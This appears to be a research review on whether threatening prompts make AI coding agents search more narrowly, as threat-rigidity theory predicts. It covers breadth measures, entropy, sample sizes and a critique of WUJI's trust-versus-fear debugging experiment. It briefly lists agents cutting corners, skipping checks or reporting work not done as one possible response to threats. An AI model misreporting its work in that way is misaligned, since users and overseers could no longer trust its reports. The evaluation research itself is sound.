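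The distinction is plausible but can be hard to apply. A company that runs out of money soon loses control of its future as well. In earlier studies, managers' ratings of the two kinds of threat correlated at 0.50 to 0.56, so managers often saw both in the same event. George and colleagues suggest that a manager who cannot tell which kind of threat it is may respond in both ways at once, for example by changing how the firm works while keeping up a conventional appearance. That could well be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because both change and conformity would then fit it.

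A further problem is that George and colleagues count an action as rigid if it copies other organisations, even if it is new to the firm. For example, Eastern European companies that adopted Western business methods after communism count as conforming, although they were abandoning their old routines. George and colleagues also leave out firms that respond to a threat by doing nothing, which is perhaps the plainest form of rigidity. Their account is therefore better at predicting whether a firm will copy other organisations than whether it will return to its own routines.

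Which theory applies may also depend on what managers know about the risk and how much they could lose. William Ocasio argued that prospect theory deals with choices where people know the odds, and threat rigidity with situations where they don't. George and colleagues note that when uncertainty and potential losses become extreme, even prospect theory makes predictions closer to those of threat rigidity. A company might then experiment after one bad year but stop experimenting when it faces bankruptcy. None of these proposals has enough evidence to settle the matter, so we can't safely assume that every threat will narrow a firm's search.

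### Preventing rigidity without treating fear

In a second experiment, Kamphuis studied 174 Dutch officer cadets in 58 teams. Some teams had training in which they clarified each member's role and discussed how to combine what they knew. Threat harmed coordination in the untrained teams but not in the trained ones. The training didn't address fear, which suggests that fear may not be the only cause of rigidity, although cadets who understood their team better may also have felt calmer.

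Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede (2009), in *Reexamining threat rigidity*, similarly argue that organisations can reduce rigidity through the way they work. One of their examples is crew resource management, aviation training that encourages crew members to share information and question the captain. Even a terrified junior pilot can report a warning light if doing so is a duty.

Part of the theory, then, doesn't depend on arousal. The product manager with 120 messages would miss most of them even if she were calm. So a language model's lack of bodily arousal doesn't prove that it cannot become rigid. But a threatening sentence in a system prompt does not flood the model with messages or move its decisions up a hierarchy.

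## What would the theory predict for an AI agent, and what would be a fair test?

Two of the theory's claims apply to a single AI agent. Under threat, the agent should take in less information and rely more on well-practised responses. Researchers can check both claims without first settling whether an agent can be afraid, because the transcript records each action the agent took and each result it received.

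### What a threatened agent should do

In the case of the program that crashes when a customer's name contains an accented letter, a rigid agent should still fix the line that crashes, because the task description points to it. But it should open fewer distinct files, consider fewer explanations, revise its first explanation less often, and follow its usual procedure more closely than the same agent would without a threat. As a result, it should miss more hidden issues.

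The prediction about the obvious fault matters as much as the others. If a threatened agent also fails to fix the reported crash, it has become worse at debugging in general, and narrowed attention would be a poor explanation.

The theory predicts a loss of breadth, or the number of different places and explanations an agent examines. It predicts much less about depth, or how far the agent follows one line of enquiry. Suppose one agent opens only two files but follows the accented letter through 15 steps until it finds where the text goes wrong. Another opens 12 files, glances at each and notices missing error checks in five of them. Both have found hidden issues, but only the second searched widely, so finding hidden issues does not by itself show whether a search has narrowed.

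The total number of steps doesn't measure narrowing either, because 20 steps might mean two steps on each of ten files or ten steps on each of two files. A threatened agent could even take more steps than usual and still be rigid, if they were all in one place. A tight limit on steps would spoil the test, since an agent that dug deeper would have to look in fewer places.

### Measuring breadth from a transcript

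The simplest measure of breadth is the number of different files an agent opens. *RepoMirage* (2026) sensibly counts a file only if the agent saw its contents, not just its name in a list, and counts it once however often the agent returns to it.

Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, divided the number of files an agent read or edited by the number it changed in its final solution. This ratio would be misleading in a test of threats because it can hide a narrower investigation. An agent that read or edited 20 files and changed four would score five, and so would an agent that read or edited only five and changed one.

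Searching more widely does not always improve an agent's results. *Studying Without a Syllabus* (2026) compared the number of files agents read while preparing for tasks with their later scores. The relationship was nearly flat on two benchmarks, negative on a third and positive on a fourth. *SWE-Misbehavior* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counts reading unneeded files as misbehaviour. A test should therefore report how widely the agent searched separately from whether it found the hidden issues.

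To count explanations, researchers could borrow a rule from *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), which examines how models diagnose faults in cloud systems. It treats a model as anchored on one idea if the model offers fewer than two reasonable alternatives and goes straight to a definite cause. But the rule relies mostly on what the model writes down, and a threat might make an agent write less without changing what it checks.

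*DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured revision through agents' actions instead. It gave agents reports of 120 real faults in large systems that run across many computers and asked which code was responsible. A run counted as a "late recovery" if the agent's final answer lay outside the first two source files it had opened. This happened in 26 of the 124 runs that could be analysed (21%), and in only 9 of the 80 successful ones. In one case, the report focused on how servers reach agreement, so agents often searched only the folder containing the agreement code, but the faulty file was in a different folder.

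These agents had not been threatened, and coding agents often search narrowly anyway. Narrow search after a threat therefore doesn't show that the threat caused it unless the same agent searches more widely without one. Late recovery also has to be interpreted carefully, because an agent that opens the right file first has nothing to recover from. This probably explains part of the low figure for successful runs. The measure would work best on faults where the obvious first file is the wrong one.

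It is harder to tell whether an agent is relying on its default procedure. One approach is to repeat a task and measure how much the runs differ. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) does this with Jaccard distance, which is the share of all the files read in two runs that only one of them read. If one run reads files A, B and C and another reads B, C and D, only one run read A and only one read D, so the distance is two out of four, or 0.5. Jiang and colleagues found that a small difference in an early search could send runs into different parts of a program, so two equally rigid runs might read quite different files. Threat might therefore make an agent more rigid without producing the smaller distances one might expect.

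The order of actions is probably a better guide. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) measures how varied an agent's short sequences of actions are, for example whether it moves from exploring to editing the same way each time. Researchers could treat the agent's most common sequence without a threat as its default and check whether a threat makes that sequence more frequent.

Software should do as much of this counting as possible. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, asked six language models to find patterns in transcripts, including how many files an agent had read. On a scale where an exact search scores 1, the best model scored 0.28. Software makes mistakes too, so someone should check a sample by hand. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, found that their program agreed with the consensus of six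 models on the main type of action 82% of the time.

### An example with entropy

A count of files ignores how an agent divides its work among them. Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread, takes this into account:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of steps the agent spent on file i, and H is the entropy in bits. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) applies the formula to the types of action an agent takes, but the formula works equally well for files.

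Suppose an agent takes ten steps and spends two on each of five files. Each file's share is 0.2, so the entropy is 5 × 0.2 × 2.32 = 2.32 bits. Under threat, the same agent spends eight steps on one file and one on each of two others, so the entropy falls to 0.8 × 0.32 + 2 × 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.92 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally used files that would have the same entropy, which is easier to interpret.

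| Steps on each file | Files opened | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of equally used files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5 | 2.32 | 5.0 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.92 | 1.9 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1.77 | 3.4 |

The agent in the last row opened as many files as the one in the top row, but its entropy is lower because it examined one of them in depth. Entropy therefore depends on both breadth and depth, so a researcher who used it alone might mistake a deeper search for a narrower one.

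Shayanfar and colleagues point out that dividing entropy by its maximum gives work spread evenly over two files the same score as work spread evenly over ten. The division keeps every result between zero and one, but it hides the difference that matters here.

Arigbabu notes that low entropy can indicate focus as well as rigidity. In Oderinwale's comparison, the model Claude 3.5 ran in software called SWE-agent and solved 24% of tasks with an action entropy of 5.56 bits. In Agentless, which takes every task through the same fixed stages, it solved 41% with an entropy of zero. The number of distinct files is a better main measure of breadth, and entropy is a useful supplement.

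### Other effects a threat could have

A threatening prompt might leave an agent's search unchanged or change it for reasons that have nothing to do with rigidity.

| Explanation | Breadth | Depth | What would set it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat narrows the search | Less | Same or more | The agent finds the obvious fault but misses more hidden ones |
| The threat does nothing | Same | Same | Any difference stays within a margin that researchers set in advance |
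| The threat signals high stakes and raises effort | More | More | A calm statement that the job is important has the same effect |
| Orders attached to the threat do the work | More | More | The orders work without the threat, and the threat does nothing without the orders |
| The threat distracts | Same or more | Less | The agent abandons leads and sometimes misses the obvious fault |
| The threat encourages cutting corners | Less | Less | The agent stops early, skips checks or reports work it has not done |

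Rigidity and cutting corners both predict that the agent will open fewer files, but a rigid agent keeps working in one place, while an agent that cuts corners does less work altogether. Depth is therefore worth measuring as well as the number of files opened.

Badertdinov and Golubev analysed 143,209 transcripts, including some from Claude Opus 4.8 at different effort settings. From the lowest setting to the highest, the average number of actions rose from 31.3 to 54.4, and exploring and reading made up more than half of the increase. The share of runs in which the agent reviewed its changes after its last edit rose from 13% to 67%, but reading as a share of all actions hardly changed. If a threat makes an agent try harder, the effect may therefore appear in the number of files it reads but not in the share of its actions spent reading.

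There is also strong evidence that orders can widen a search. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) studied the standing instructions that developers write for coding agents. Agents used one tool 1.6 times per task when the instructions mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when they did not. Agents given these instructions also read more files, searched more and ran more tests, which raised costs by over 20% but did not significantly improve their success rate. An order such as "Exhaust ALL options", which WUJI put in a threatening prompt, could therefore widen a search even without the threat.

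### A fair test

To separate the effect of a threat from the effect of the instructions that come with it, researchers can give each agent a prompt containing a threat, procedural instructions, both or neither. The instructions might be to list three possible causes and check each one. Neutral text of the same length, such as a description of the company's offices, should replace any missing threat or instructions so that prompt length can't explain the result.

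Suppose agents open 10 files on average with neither the instructions nor the threat, 14 with the instructions alone, 9 with the threat alone and 13 with both. The instructions add four files and the threat removes one. A researcher who compared only "both" with "neither" would see a gain of three files and might well conclude that threats make agents open more files.

A fifth prompt should calmly explain that the job is important, because an agent also learns something about the stakes from a threat. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) show how to make this kind of comparison. They wrote several versions of 381 programming requests while keeping the underlying task and reference solution the same. Writing style had only small effects, which varied across the seven models tested, but stating how the program should behave raised success at fixing faults by about 8 percentage points.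 They did not test threats, but their results suggest that the information in a threat could matter more than its tone.

The software around the model must stay the same too. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) notes that earlier studies of transcripts used different models in different agents, so nobody could tell whether the model or the software caused a difference. The two results for Claude 3.5 show how large the software's effect can be.

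Researchers should plant the hidden issues themselves, because nobody knows how many faults remain in an ordinary program, and a low count could mean that the agent missed them or that there were few to find. They could put some faults close to the reported crash and others several files away, where a narrow search would be more likely to miss them. Some tasks should need only one or two clues and others many, because Easterbrook's hypothesis allows that a mild threat could help with simple tasks.

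Tasks must also be neither too easy nor too hard, because a prompt is unlikely to change the result of a task that an agent always passes or always fails. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, gave the same 15 tasks to two agents, Claude Code and Codex. On six of them, one agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed, while the other always passed or always failed. Researchers should test several models, so they need to try out the tasks on each one first.

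A fair test also has to count false reports, because an agent can find more hidden issues by reporting everything that looks suspicious. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 identified 70% of the faulty pieces of code and the older GPT-5.2-Codex identified 60%. But GPT-5.5 was right about only 37% of the pieces it named, compared with 46% for the older model. Someone has to check any report that doesn't match a planted fault, because it may describe a real fault that nobody planted.

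Whoever scores the transcript should not know which prompt the agent received, so the researchers would have to remove the prompt and any passage where the agent mentions the threat. Scoring involves judgement. When Jiang and colleagues re-examined 20 diagnoses that had scored zero, they found that four explained the failure correctly but attributed it to a different part of the code.

### How many runs it would take

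Agents behave differently from one run to the next, even with identical prompts. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 transcripts and found that runs often diverged within the first few per cent of the text. Scores still varied at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. A test therefore needs enough runs to distinguish the effect of a threat from ordinary variation. The approximate number for each condition is:

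n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference the researchers want to detect. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

WUJI's agents found about 39 hidden issues per run without a threat, where a run covered nine debugging scenarios. The standard deviation was 4.9 without the threat and 8.0 with it, so 6 is a reasonable working figure. Reliably detecting a 10% drop, or 3.9 issues, would then require 38 runs per condition (2 × 7.84 × 36 / 15.2 = 37.1). If the standard deviation is 8, it would require about 66. WUJI used five runs per condition, which would reliably detect only a drop of about 12 issues or more, nearly a third of the total.

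With four prompts and nine scenarios, 38 runs per condition come to 1,368 debugging sessions for each model. Researchers could use half as many if the threat has the same effect with and without the instructions, because they could then combine the groups. To detect a difference of 3.9 issues between the two effects, they would need about 75 runs per condition. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) similarly estimates that it takes about 21 runs of each version to detect one particular model upgrade, and 39 to 113 to tell different agents apart on the same model.

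More runs can't make up for too few tasks, though, since 38 runs of the same nine scenarios mainly show what happens in those nine. Khatri estimated that an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in success rate would require 120 to 200 tasks, and argued that extra repeats barely help. But in Khatri's own simulation with 17 tasks, going from 3 repeats to 10 raised the chance of detecting a 15-point change from 13% to 58%.

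Researchers also need to choose their main measure before they start. Badertdinov and Golubev repeatedly split the runs of a single agent into two halves and compared them on six measures. In 31% of the splits, the halves appeared to differ on at least one measure, although the agent and its settings were the same. The number of distinct files is the natural choice for a test of threat rigidity, but a developer may care more about hidden issues. The figure of 38 runs applies only to hidden issues, so a test based on files would need a pilot study to measure how much the file count varies.

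To show that a threat has little or no effect, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether all plausible values of the effect lie within a margin chosen beforehand. A statistically nonsignificant result is not enough. Khatri used an equivalence test to conclude that context files changed success rates by less than 10 points for Claude Code and less than 15 for Codex. If a threat has no effect on hidden issues, about 41 runs per condition would give an 80% chance of showing that any change is smaller than 10%.

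## What happened when a debugging agent was threatened?

WUJI's *Trust Over Fear* is probably the most direct test so far of whether a threat narrows a coding agent's search. The threatened agent took slightly more steps and found slightly more hidden issues than the same model without a threat, the opposite of what threat-rigidity theory predicts. WUJI concluded that fear has no effect on AI agents. But five runs of each kind are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

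### How the experiment worked

WUJI built nine debugging scenarios from real faults in one working AI system. The system has about 3,000 lines of code and turns scanned documents into text, trains a model on that text and answers questions. In six scenarios, the agent had a particular fault to fix, such as a failed database connection. In the other three, it reviewed part of the system for problems, for example in a security audit. Every agent used Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025.

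In the first study, WUJI ran the sessions by hand and compared an agent that had no special framing with one that used NoPUA, WUJI's own alternative to the threatening add-on *pua*. The study did not include a threatened agent. NoPUA quotes the *Dao De Jing* and tells the agent that it is capable and that the problem deserves its full effort.

The second study did include threats. WUJI automated the sessions and ran all nine scenarios five times under each of three conditions: no framing, NoPUA, and a fear-framed prompt that threatened replacement. This produced 135 sessions, but WUJI's statistical tests compared totals for whole runs, so each condition contributed only five totals.

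### The threatened agent searched slightly more

GitPedia's *Nopua* (2026), an automatically generated copy of the project's GitHub page, gives the results of the second study. The table shows the average for one run of all nine scenarios, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Measure | No framing | Threats | NoPUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation steps | 27.6 (9.5) | 30.8 (5.2) | 48.0 (11.8) |
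| Hidden issues found | 38.6 (4.9) | 42.4 (8.0) | 48.2 (3.4) |
| All issues found | 69.0 (6.8) | 73.8 (8.3) | 83.0 (6.5) |
| Changes of approach | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |

The threatened agent took 12% more steps than the agent with no framing, and found 10% more hidden issues and 7% more issues overall. Subtracting hidden issues from the total leaves 30.4 surface issues with no framing and 31.4 under threat. The number of surface issues therefore stayed about the same, as the theory predicts, but the number of hidden issues rose, whereas the theory predicts a fall.

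The theory also predicts that a threatened agent will stick to its first idea. The experiment couldn't test this because the agent with no framing didn't change its approach in any of its 45 sessions, so a threat couldn't have made such changes less frequent.

None of the four measures counts how many different files the agent opened, and the number of steps is a poor substitute. An agent with no framing took about three steps per scenario and found about 2.5 issues per step, so one step must often have turned up several issues.

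The threat came with an order to exhaust all options, which could also have hidden a small narrowing effect. Nothing in the data suggests it did, but no group received the order without the threat, so the experiment can't rule it out.

### Why the "no effect" result is weak

WUJI reported that threats made no statistically significant difference to any measure. For hidden issues the p-value was 0.313, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this extreme about 31% of the time.

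WUJI used a test that could not have given a significant result, however large the effect. The test, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, pairs each threatened run with a run that had no framing and uses the size and direction of the five differences. If the threat has no effect, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns of signs. The two most extreme patterns are all positive and all negative, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, which is above the usual limit of 0.05.

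WUJI used an easier test to compare NoPUA's hidden issues with those of the unframed agent. This was a Mann–Whitney test, which treats the runs as two separate groups instead of pairs. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. NoPUA's result was 0.016. Under the paired test, NoPUA's advantage could not have been significant either. The unpaired test makes more sense for both comparisons, because the runs were independent and there is no obvious reason to match the first run in one group with the first in another.

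Using a better test would probably not make the effect of threats significant. An ordinary unpaired comparison based on the averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.4 for hidden issues. But it also shows how little the experiment can rule out. The threatened agent found 3.8 more hidden issues per run, and a rough 95% confidence interval for that difference is:

3.8 ± 2.39 × √(4.9²/5 + 8.0²/5) = 3.8 ± 10.0

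The plausible values therefore run from about −6 to +14. Threats could make the agent miss 16% of the hidden issues it would otherwise find, which would be a serious loss, or help it find 36% more, which would exceed NoPUA's observed gain of 25%. The interval for steps is wider, from about 9 fewer to 15 more.

The evidence that trust works better than fear is also weaker than WUJI's summary suggests. The agent found 5.8 more hidden issues per run with NoPUA than with the threatening prompt, but this difference wasn't significant (p = 0.249). WUJI acknowledges that five runs may have been too few to detect it. The agent did take significantly more steps with NoPUA. GitPedia repeats the project's slogan, "Fear doesn't work on AI. Trust does", though the evidence for it is clear for steps but not for hidden issues.

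Two other statistics in the second study look wrong or misleading. WUJI gives p = 0.008 for NoPUA's 74% increase in steps, but this figure comes from a Kruskal–Wallis test of all three groups, which shows only that at least one group differs from another. A direct comparison would probably be significant too, because the gap is large. For the effect of threats on steps, WUJI reports a Wilcoxon statistic of 4 and a p-value of 1.000, but a statistic of 4 from five pairs gives a p-value of about 0.44, or 0.88 if one pair was tied. Neither mistake changes which results count as significant, and the effect sizes WUJI reports for this study agree with the averages and standard deviations.

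### Problems with the first study's figures

WUJI's headline result is that the NoPUA agent found 59% more hidden issues than the unframed agent in the first study. That study provides no evidence about threats. Its results are the main support for the claim that trust works, but the published figures are inconsistent.

According to the paper, the NoPUA agent found 51 hidden issues but only 33 issues in total, although the total is supposed to include the hidden ones. Most likely, the 33 are surface issues that WUJI labelled wrongly, since the paper's summary describes them as "surface-level". In that case, the NoPUA agent found 84 issues altogether and the unframed agent about 71, close to the averages of 83 and 69 in the second study. WUJI would then be wrong to say that the NoPUA agent found fewer issues in total, because it would have found about 18% more.

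The reported significance test also doesn't match the paper's results table. WUJI reports a Wilcoxon statistic of W = 45 for hidden issues across the nine scenarios. The test ranks the nine differences from 1 to 9, and those ranks add up to 45, so W can reach 45 only if NoPUA wins every scenario. But the table shows a tie in scenario 6. The test normally drops ties, which leaves eight differences and a maximum W of 36. The reported p-value of 0.002 is also the one-sided value for nine wins, and the two-sided value would be 0.004. If NoPUA won the other eight scenarios, the result would still be significant, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.008.

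Scenario 6 is also WUJI's main example of how trust helps. It involved a fault in how the system split Unicode text (Unicode is the standard that covers accented letters and non-Latin scripts). The unframed agent looked at the file named in the task, noted that it could not reproduce the fault from that code, and stopped. The NoPUA agent traced the text back through two more modules and found that an earlier step was causing the problem. WUJI reports that the NoPUA agent discovered five hidden issues and that the unframed agent found none of them. Yet the table lists the same number of hidden issues for both agents in this scenario. The unframed agent could have found different ones, but it's hard to see how it could have found as many after stopping at the first file.

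GitPedia's copy of the project page has another version of the same study, with different figures in its summary and in its scenario-by-scenario results.

| First study | Paper | Project page, summary | Project page, scenarios added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden issues, no framing | About 32 | 25 | 31 |
| Hidden issues, NoPUA | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| "Total" issues, no framing | About 39 | 40 | 39 |
| "Total" issues, NoPUA | 33 | 44 | 33 |

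The project's claim of 104% more hidden issues depends on the figure of 25. Its own scenario results give 31, which reduces the gain to 65%. The project page also lists a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and three self-corrections by the NoPUA agent, compared with six in the paper. In the project's scenario results, NoPUA finds more hidden issues in all nine scenarios, including scenario 6 (five to three), so W = 45 would be correct. These results also give an effect size of about 2.29, close to the paper's 2.28. WUJI may therefore have calculated the statistics from the project's figures and made a mistake in the paper's table. It is hard to be sure which version is right without the original transcripts.

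The project page claims, without basis, that a "fear-driven agent" missed 51 serious hidden bugs that the trust-driven agent found. The first study had no fear-driven agent. Fifty-one is the total number of hidden issues that the NoPUA agent found, and the agent it was compared with found between 25 and 32.

### Did trust make the agent dig deeper?

WUJI describes the first study as showing a trade-off between depth and breadth, in which the NoPUA agent found 15% fewer surface issues but investigated each one more thoroughly. This trade-off disappeared in the second study, where NoPUA found more surface issues and more deep ones. It found 34.8 surface issues per run, 14% more than the unframed agent's 30.4.

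WUJI also uses "breadth" to mean how many surface issues an agent lists, but an agent can list many issues after searching only one file. If breadth means how many places the agent looks, the NoPUA agent searched more widely in the first study as well. In scenario 6, it examined at least three modules, while the other agent stopped at one.

WUJI also mislabels figures it presents as evidence of greater depth. It states that in the debugging scenarios the NoPUA agent took 4.2 steps per issue and the unframed agent 2.3, but the scenario results show that these are steps per scenario. The NoPUA agent took more steps over the whole study (42 compared with 23), but it also found more issues, so the increase in steps per issue was much smaller than these figures suggest.

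### A method as well as a mood

NoPUA contains far more than encouragement. wuji-labs' *NoPUA*, the text of the add-on, includes a five-step method for an agent that is stuck:

1. Stop and list everything tried so far, looking for a shared assumption.
2. Read the error message word by word, search for it, read the source code and check each assumption.
3. Ask whether the latest attempts are only variations on the same idea.
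4. Try something fundamentally different, with a clear way to tell whether it worked.
5. After solving the problem, look for similar ones elsewhere.

Other parts of the text tell the agent to check "other files for same pattern" after it fixes a bug and to test whether a change affects other parts of the program. These are almost exactly the behaviours that WUJI measured. An agent that follows an instruction to look for related bugs will find more bugs that the task did not mention, whether or not it is also told that it is trusted. NoPUA as a whole probably makes this model search more, but the results don't show that trust is the reason.

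WUJI partly accepts this. The paper lists the combined treatment as a limitation and suggests that NoPUA works "through its structured methodology rather than through emotional valence alone". WUJI also writes that "structure produces rigor". These statements are hard to reconcile with the paper's broader conclusion that a prompt's motivational framing causes deeper investigation.

The same difficulty affects the comparison with threats. On the project page, WUJI writes that NoPUA keeps every part of the method in *pua* and changes only the motivation. If the fear-framed prompt in the experiment had also contained the full method, the comparison would come fairly close to testing trust against fear. But WUJI equates the fear-framed prompt's results with having "no methodology at all", which suggests that the prompt contained much less. An agent with a detailed method and kind words did better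 than an agent with threats and perhaps a few orders. The experiment had no group that received the detailed method without kind words or threats.

The results may also be biased. WUJI invented NoPUA, wrote the scenarios and ran the first study by hand, and nobody measured whether a second person would have classified the issues the same way. WUJI suggests that "interactive probing" in those sessions may have enlarged NoPUA's advantage, which is a real concern when the person asking the questions hopes for a particular answer. The second study reduced this problem by automating the sessions, and the gain in hidden issues fell from 59% to 25%. The smaller figure is the better estimate, although it still applies to one model and one program.

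### WUJI's three explanations

WUJI offers three reasons why the threatening prompt did no better than having no framing.

The first explanation comes from regulatory focus theory, a psychological account of motivation in which people who want to avoid a loss become vigilant but do not explore. WUJI argues that threats made the agent "slightly more careful but not deeper", and cites a 3% rise in surface issues found and a 10% rise in hidden ones. But a vigilant agent that doesn't explore should improve more on surface issues, and the threatened agent found only about one more of those and nearly four more hidden ones. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, so they don't refute the explanation, but they don't support it either.

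Easterbrook's hypothesis is the second explanation. WUJI suggests that the threat may have narrowed the model's attention to the file in the task description, and finds the data consistent with this because the threatened agent took only 12% more steps than the unframed agent, while NoPUA took 74% more. But the threatened agent still took more steps than the unframed agent. NoPUA's 74% increase shows that something in NoPUA raised the number of steps, but not whether the threat reduced it.

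Both of these explanations assume that fear changed the agent's behaviour, but the experiment found no clear change. In the third explanation, WUJI suggests that the threat had no effect because a language model has no career to protect and no anxiety about being replaced. This is the simplest explanation and fits the results best, but a small or moderate effect would fit them too. The explanation also conflicts with WUJI's summary that "Fear narrows; trust opens", because fear can't narrow an investigation if it has no effect.

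### What other developers found

The maker of *pua*, tanweai, reports a result opposite to WUJI's slogan. Its test used a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, and compared the add-on only with no add-on. The agents completed every scenario in both conditions, but tanweai reports that they made 36% more fixes and 65% more checks with the add-on.

The 50% gain in hidden issues comes from five extra issues found in two of the nine scenarios, each with one pair of sessions. In a review of configuration files, the agent found six of six issues with the add-on and four without it. In an audit of a deployment script, it found nine with the add-on and six without. In the third review, both agents found all four bugs. tanweai also reports a 50% increase in tool use, but the steps listed for the nine scenarios add up to 80 without the add-on and 107 with it, an increase of 34%.

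These results don't support rigidity either, since the agent took at least as many steps with the add-on in every scenario. But the add-on's method could easily explain the step counts. tanweai credits a "proactive initiative checklist" for the better result in the configuration review. The add-on is also supposed to use harsher language only after repeated failures, and agents that completed every task may not have failed often enough to trigger much of it.

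The *pua* project is known for its threats, but its makers don't believe that fear produces the add-on's effect. *A Systematic Analysis of Emotion/Persona Prompting Effects on AI Agents* (2026), their paper, attributes 85–90% of the effect to structured instructions and about 0% to emotion. It attributes the remaining 10–15% to other effects of the threatening phrases, mainly that a distinctive phrase such as "3.25" helps the model find the right instructions in a long prompt. The makers also write that removing the threats would probably make no difference to performance. However, the percentages are guesses, and the makers report no test of the add-on without the threats.

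*Emotional Rhetoric vs Cognitive Framework*, a web page that promotes a rival add-on called PI, makes the same criticism. It also reports 48 runs comparing all three add-ons on one model.

| Average result | PI | *pua* | NoPUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues found | 9.3 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Hidden issues found | 8.8 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Debugging steps | 8.1 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Runs with a verified result | 94% | 81% | 50% |

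In this test, the agent with the threatening add-on found 69% more hidden issues than the one with NoPUA and took 69% more steps, which reverses WUJI's ranking. The page gives no standard deviations or significance tests and doesn't include an agent with no add-on, so readers can't tell from it whether threats help or harm. PI's promoters also have an obvious interest in the result, and in each of these tests the best-performing add-on belonged to the people who ran the test. Still, the page's figures are a reason to doubt that trust reliably works better than fear.

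One developer came closer to the missing comparison. *Moral Pressure Won't Fix Your AI. It's Just Intellectual Laziness* describes using *pua* successfully on code after hours of failed attempts. The developer then rebuilt the add-on with the same checklists and rules but no threats or shaming, and writes that "Performance didn't drop at all". The post includes no measurements, and people are poor judges of small differences in tools they built themselves. Still, the developer's impression matches what the makers of *pua* suspect.

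No independent group appears to have repeated WUJI's experiment. Repeating it would take fairly little work, because the sessions are automated and WUJI has published the scenarios and data.

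## What have other tests of threatening prompts found?

Several groups have tested threatening prompts on far more tasks than WUJI did, but almost none of them gave the model anything to search. Researchers typically ask the model a question and score its single answer. If a threatened model makes more mistakes, it may have overlooked part of the question, as threat-rigidity theory predicts, but it may also have reasoned badly or replied to the threat instead of the question. Researchers can't tell which happened from the score alone.

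These experiments can still show whether threats make a model's work better or worse. The best of them also test the threat separately from the orders that come with it, which WUJI's experiment did not do.

### Pressure in coding prompts

In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to everyday programming. They wrote short passages based on seven tactics that people use to influence one another at work, such as flattery, appeals to company policy and offers of a favour in return, and placed each passage before a programming task. The "pressure" passage told the model that it had no choice, that someone would be watching, and that there would be "some very negative consequences for you" if the work was not of the highest standard. In a second version, someone would review the work afterwards instead of watching. A neutral prompt asked only for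 the code.

Five open-weight models wrote about 180,000 answers. Roughly 123,000 were solutions to short, contest-style programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and the other 57,000 were fixes for real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Many of the answers were repeat attempts, and the statistical tests used only the first attempt at each task with each prompt, or about 69,000 answers.

| Measure | Pressure compared with neutral, contest problems | Pressure compared with neutral, real faults |
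|---|---|---|
| Correct code | Less often (effect size up to 0.25) | No clear difference |
| Security warnings | More (up to 0.30) | No clear difference |
| Comments explaining the code | Fewer (up to 0.28) | No clear difference |
| Length of the code | No clear difference | Longer (0.21) |

For a model that normally solves half the problems, an effect of 0.25 would be a serious loss, about 12 percentage points fewer correct solutions. The average loss was probably much smaller, more likely a few points. The analysis included about 5,000 answers to contest problems for each prompt. With that many answers, a 12-point loss would give a p-value far below the 0.002 that Deaconu and colleagues report. The larger effect may apply only to certain models or levels of difficulty.

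Deaconu and colleagues illustrate the damage with two solutions to one problem, in which a program must split a string into dictionary words and leave as few letters over as possible. Both solutions are wrong, although the paper describes the neutral one as correct. If the dictionary contains "cd" and "abc" and the string is "abcd", the best split uses "abc" and leaves one letter, but the neutral code returns two. The pressured code gets this case right but fails on an easier one, where the whole string is a single dictionary word. The pressured code is still worse, but the pair is a poor illustration of what pressure does.

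These results look more like generally worse work than narrowed attention. On Easterbrook's account, an aroused person would neglect peripheral concerns first, and security was peripheral here because the contest problems didn't ask for secure code. But the pressured models did worse at the central task of solving the problems as well as on security warnings.

The repairs to real faults were a better test in one respect, since the relevant code often spans several files, but the models had to write each repair in one go, with no tools for exploring the software or running tests. They also often got the format wrong, and even the best model produced valid Python only 57% of the time, compared with 28% for the weakest. With so many repairs failing for other reasons, a small effect of pressure on correctness would be hard to detect. The comparisons of length and security also left out unsuccessful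 repairs, so they can't show whether pressure made failed repairs narrower.

Deaconu and colleagues suggest that demanding language may often come before short, task-focused replies in the text that models learn from, and that a model could reproduce that pattern. This explanation doesn't require fear. Their measurements give it limited support. Pressured solutions to the contest problems had fewer comments but were no shorter overall, and pressured repairs were longer.

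They also advise developers to avoid "coercive or urgent language", but their experiment tested only coercive language. Neither pressure prompt mentions a deadline. Urgency needs a separate test because an order to hurry is itself a reason to check less. If an agent opens only two files because it was told to save time, it is following instructions, and its behavior can be explained without a theory of threat.

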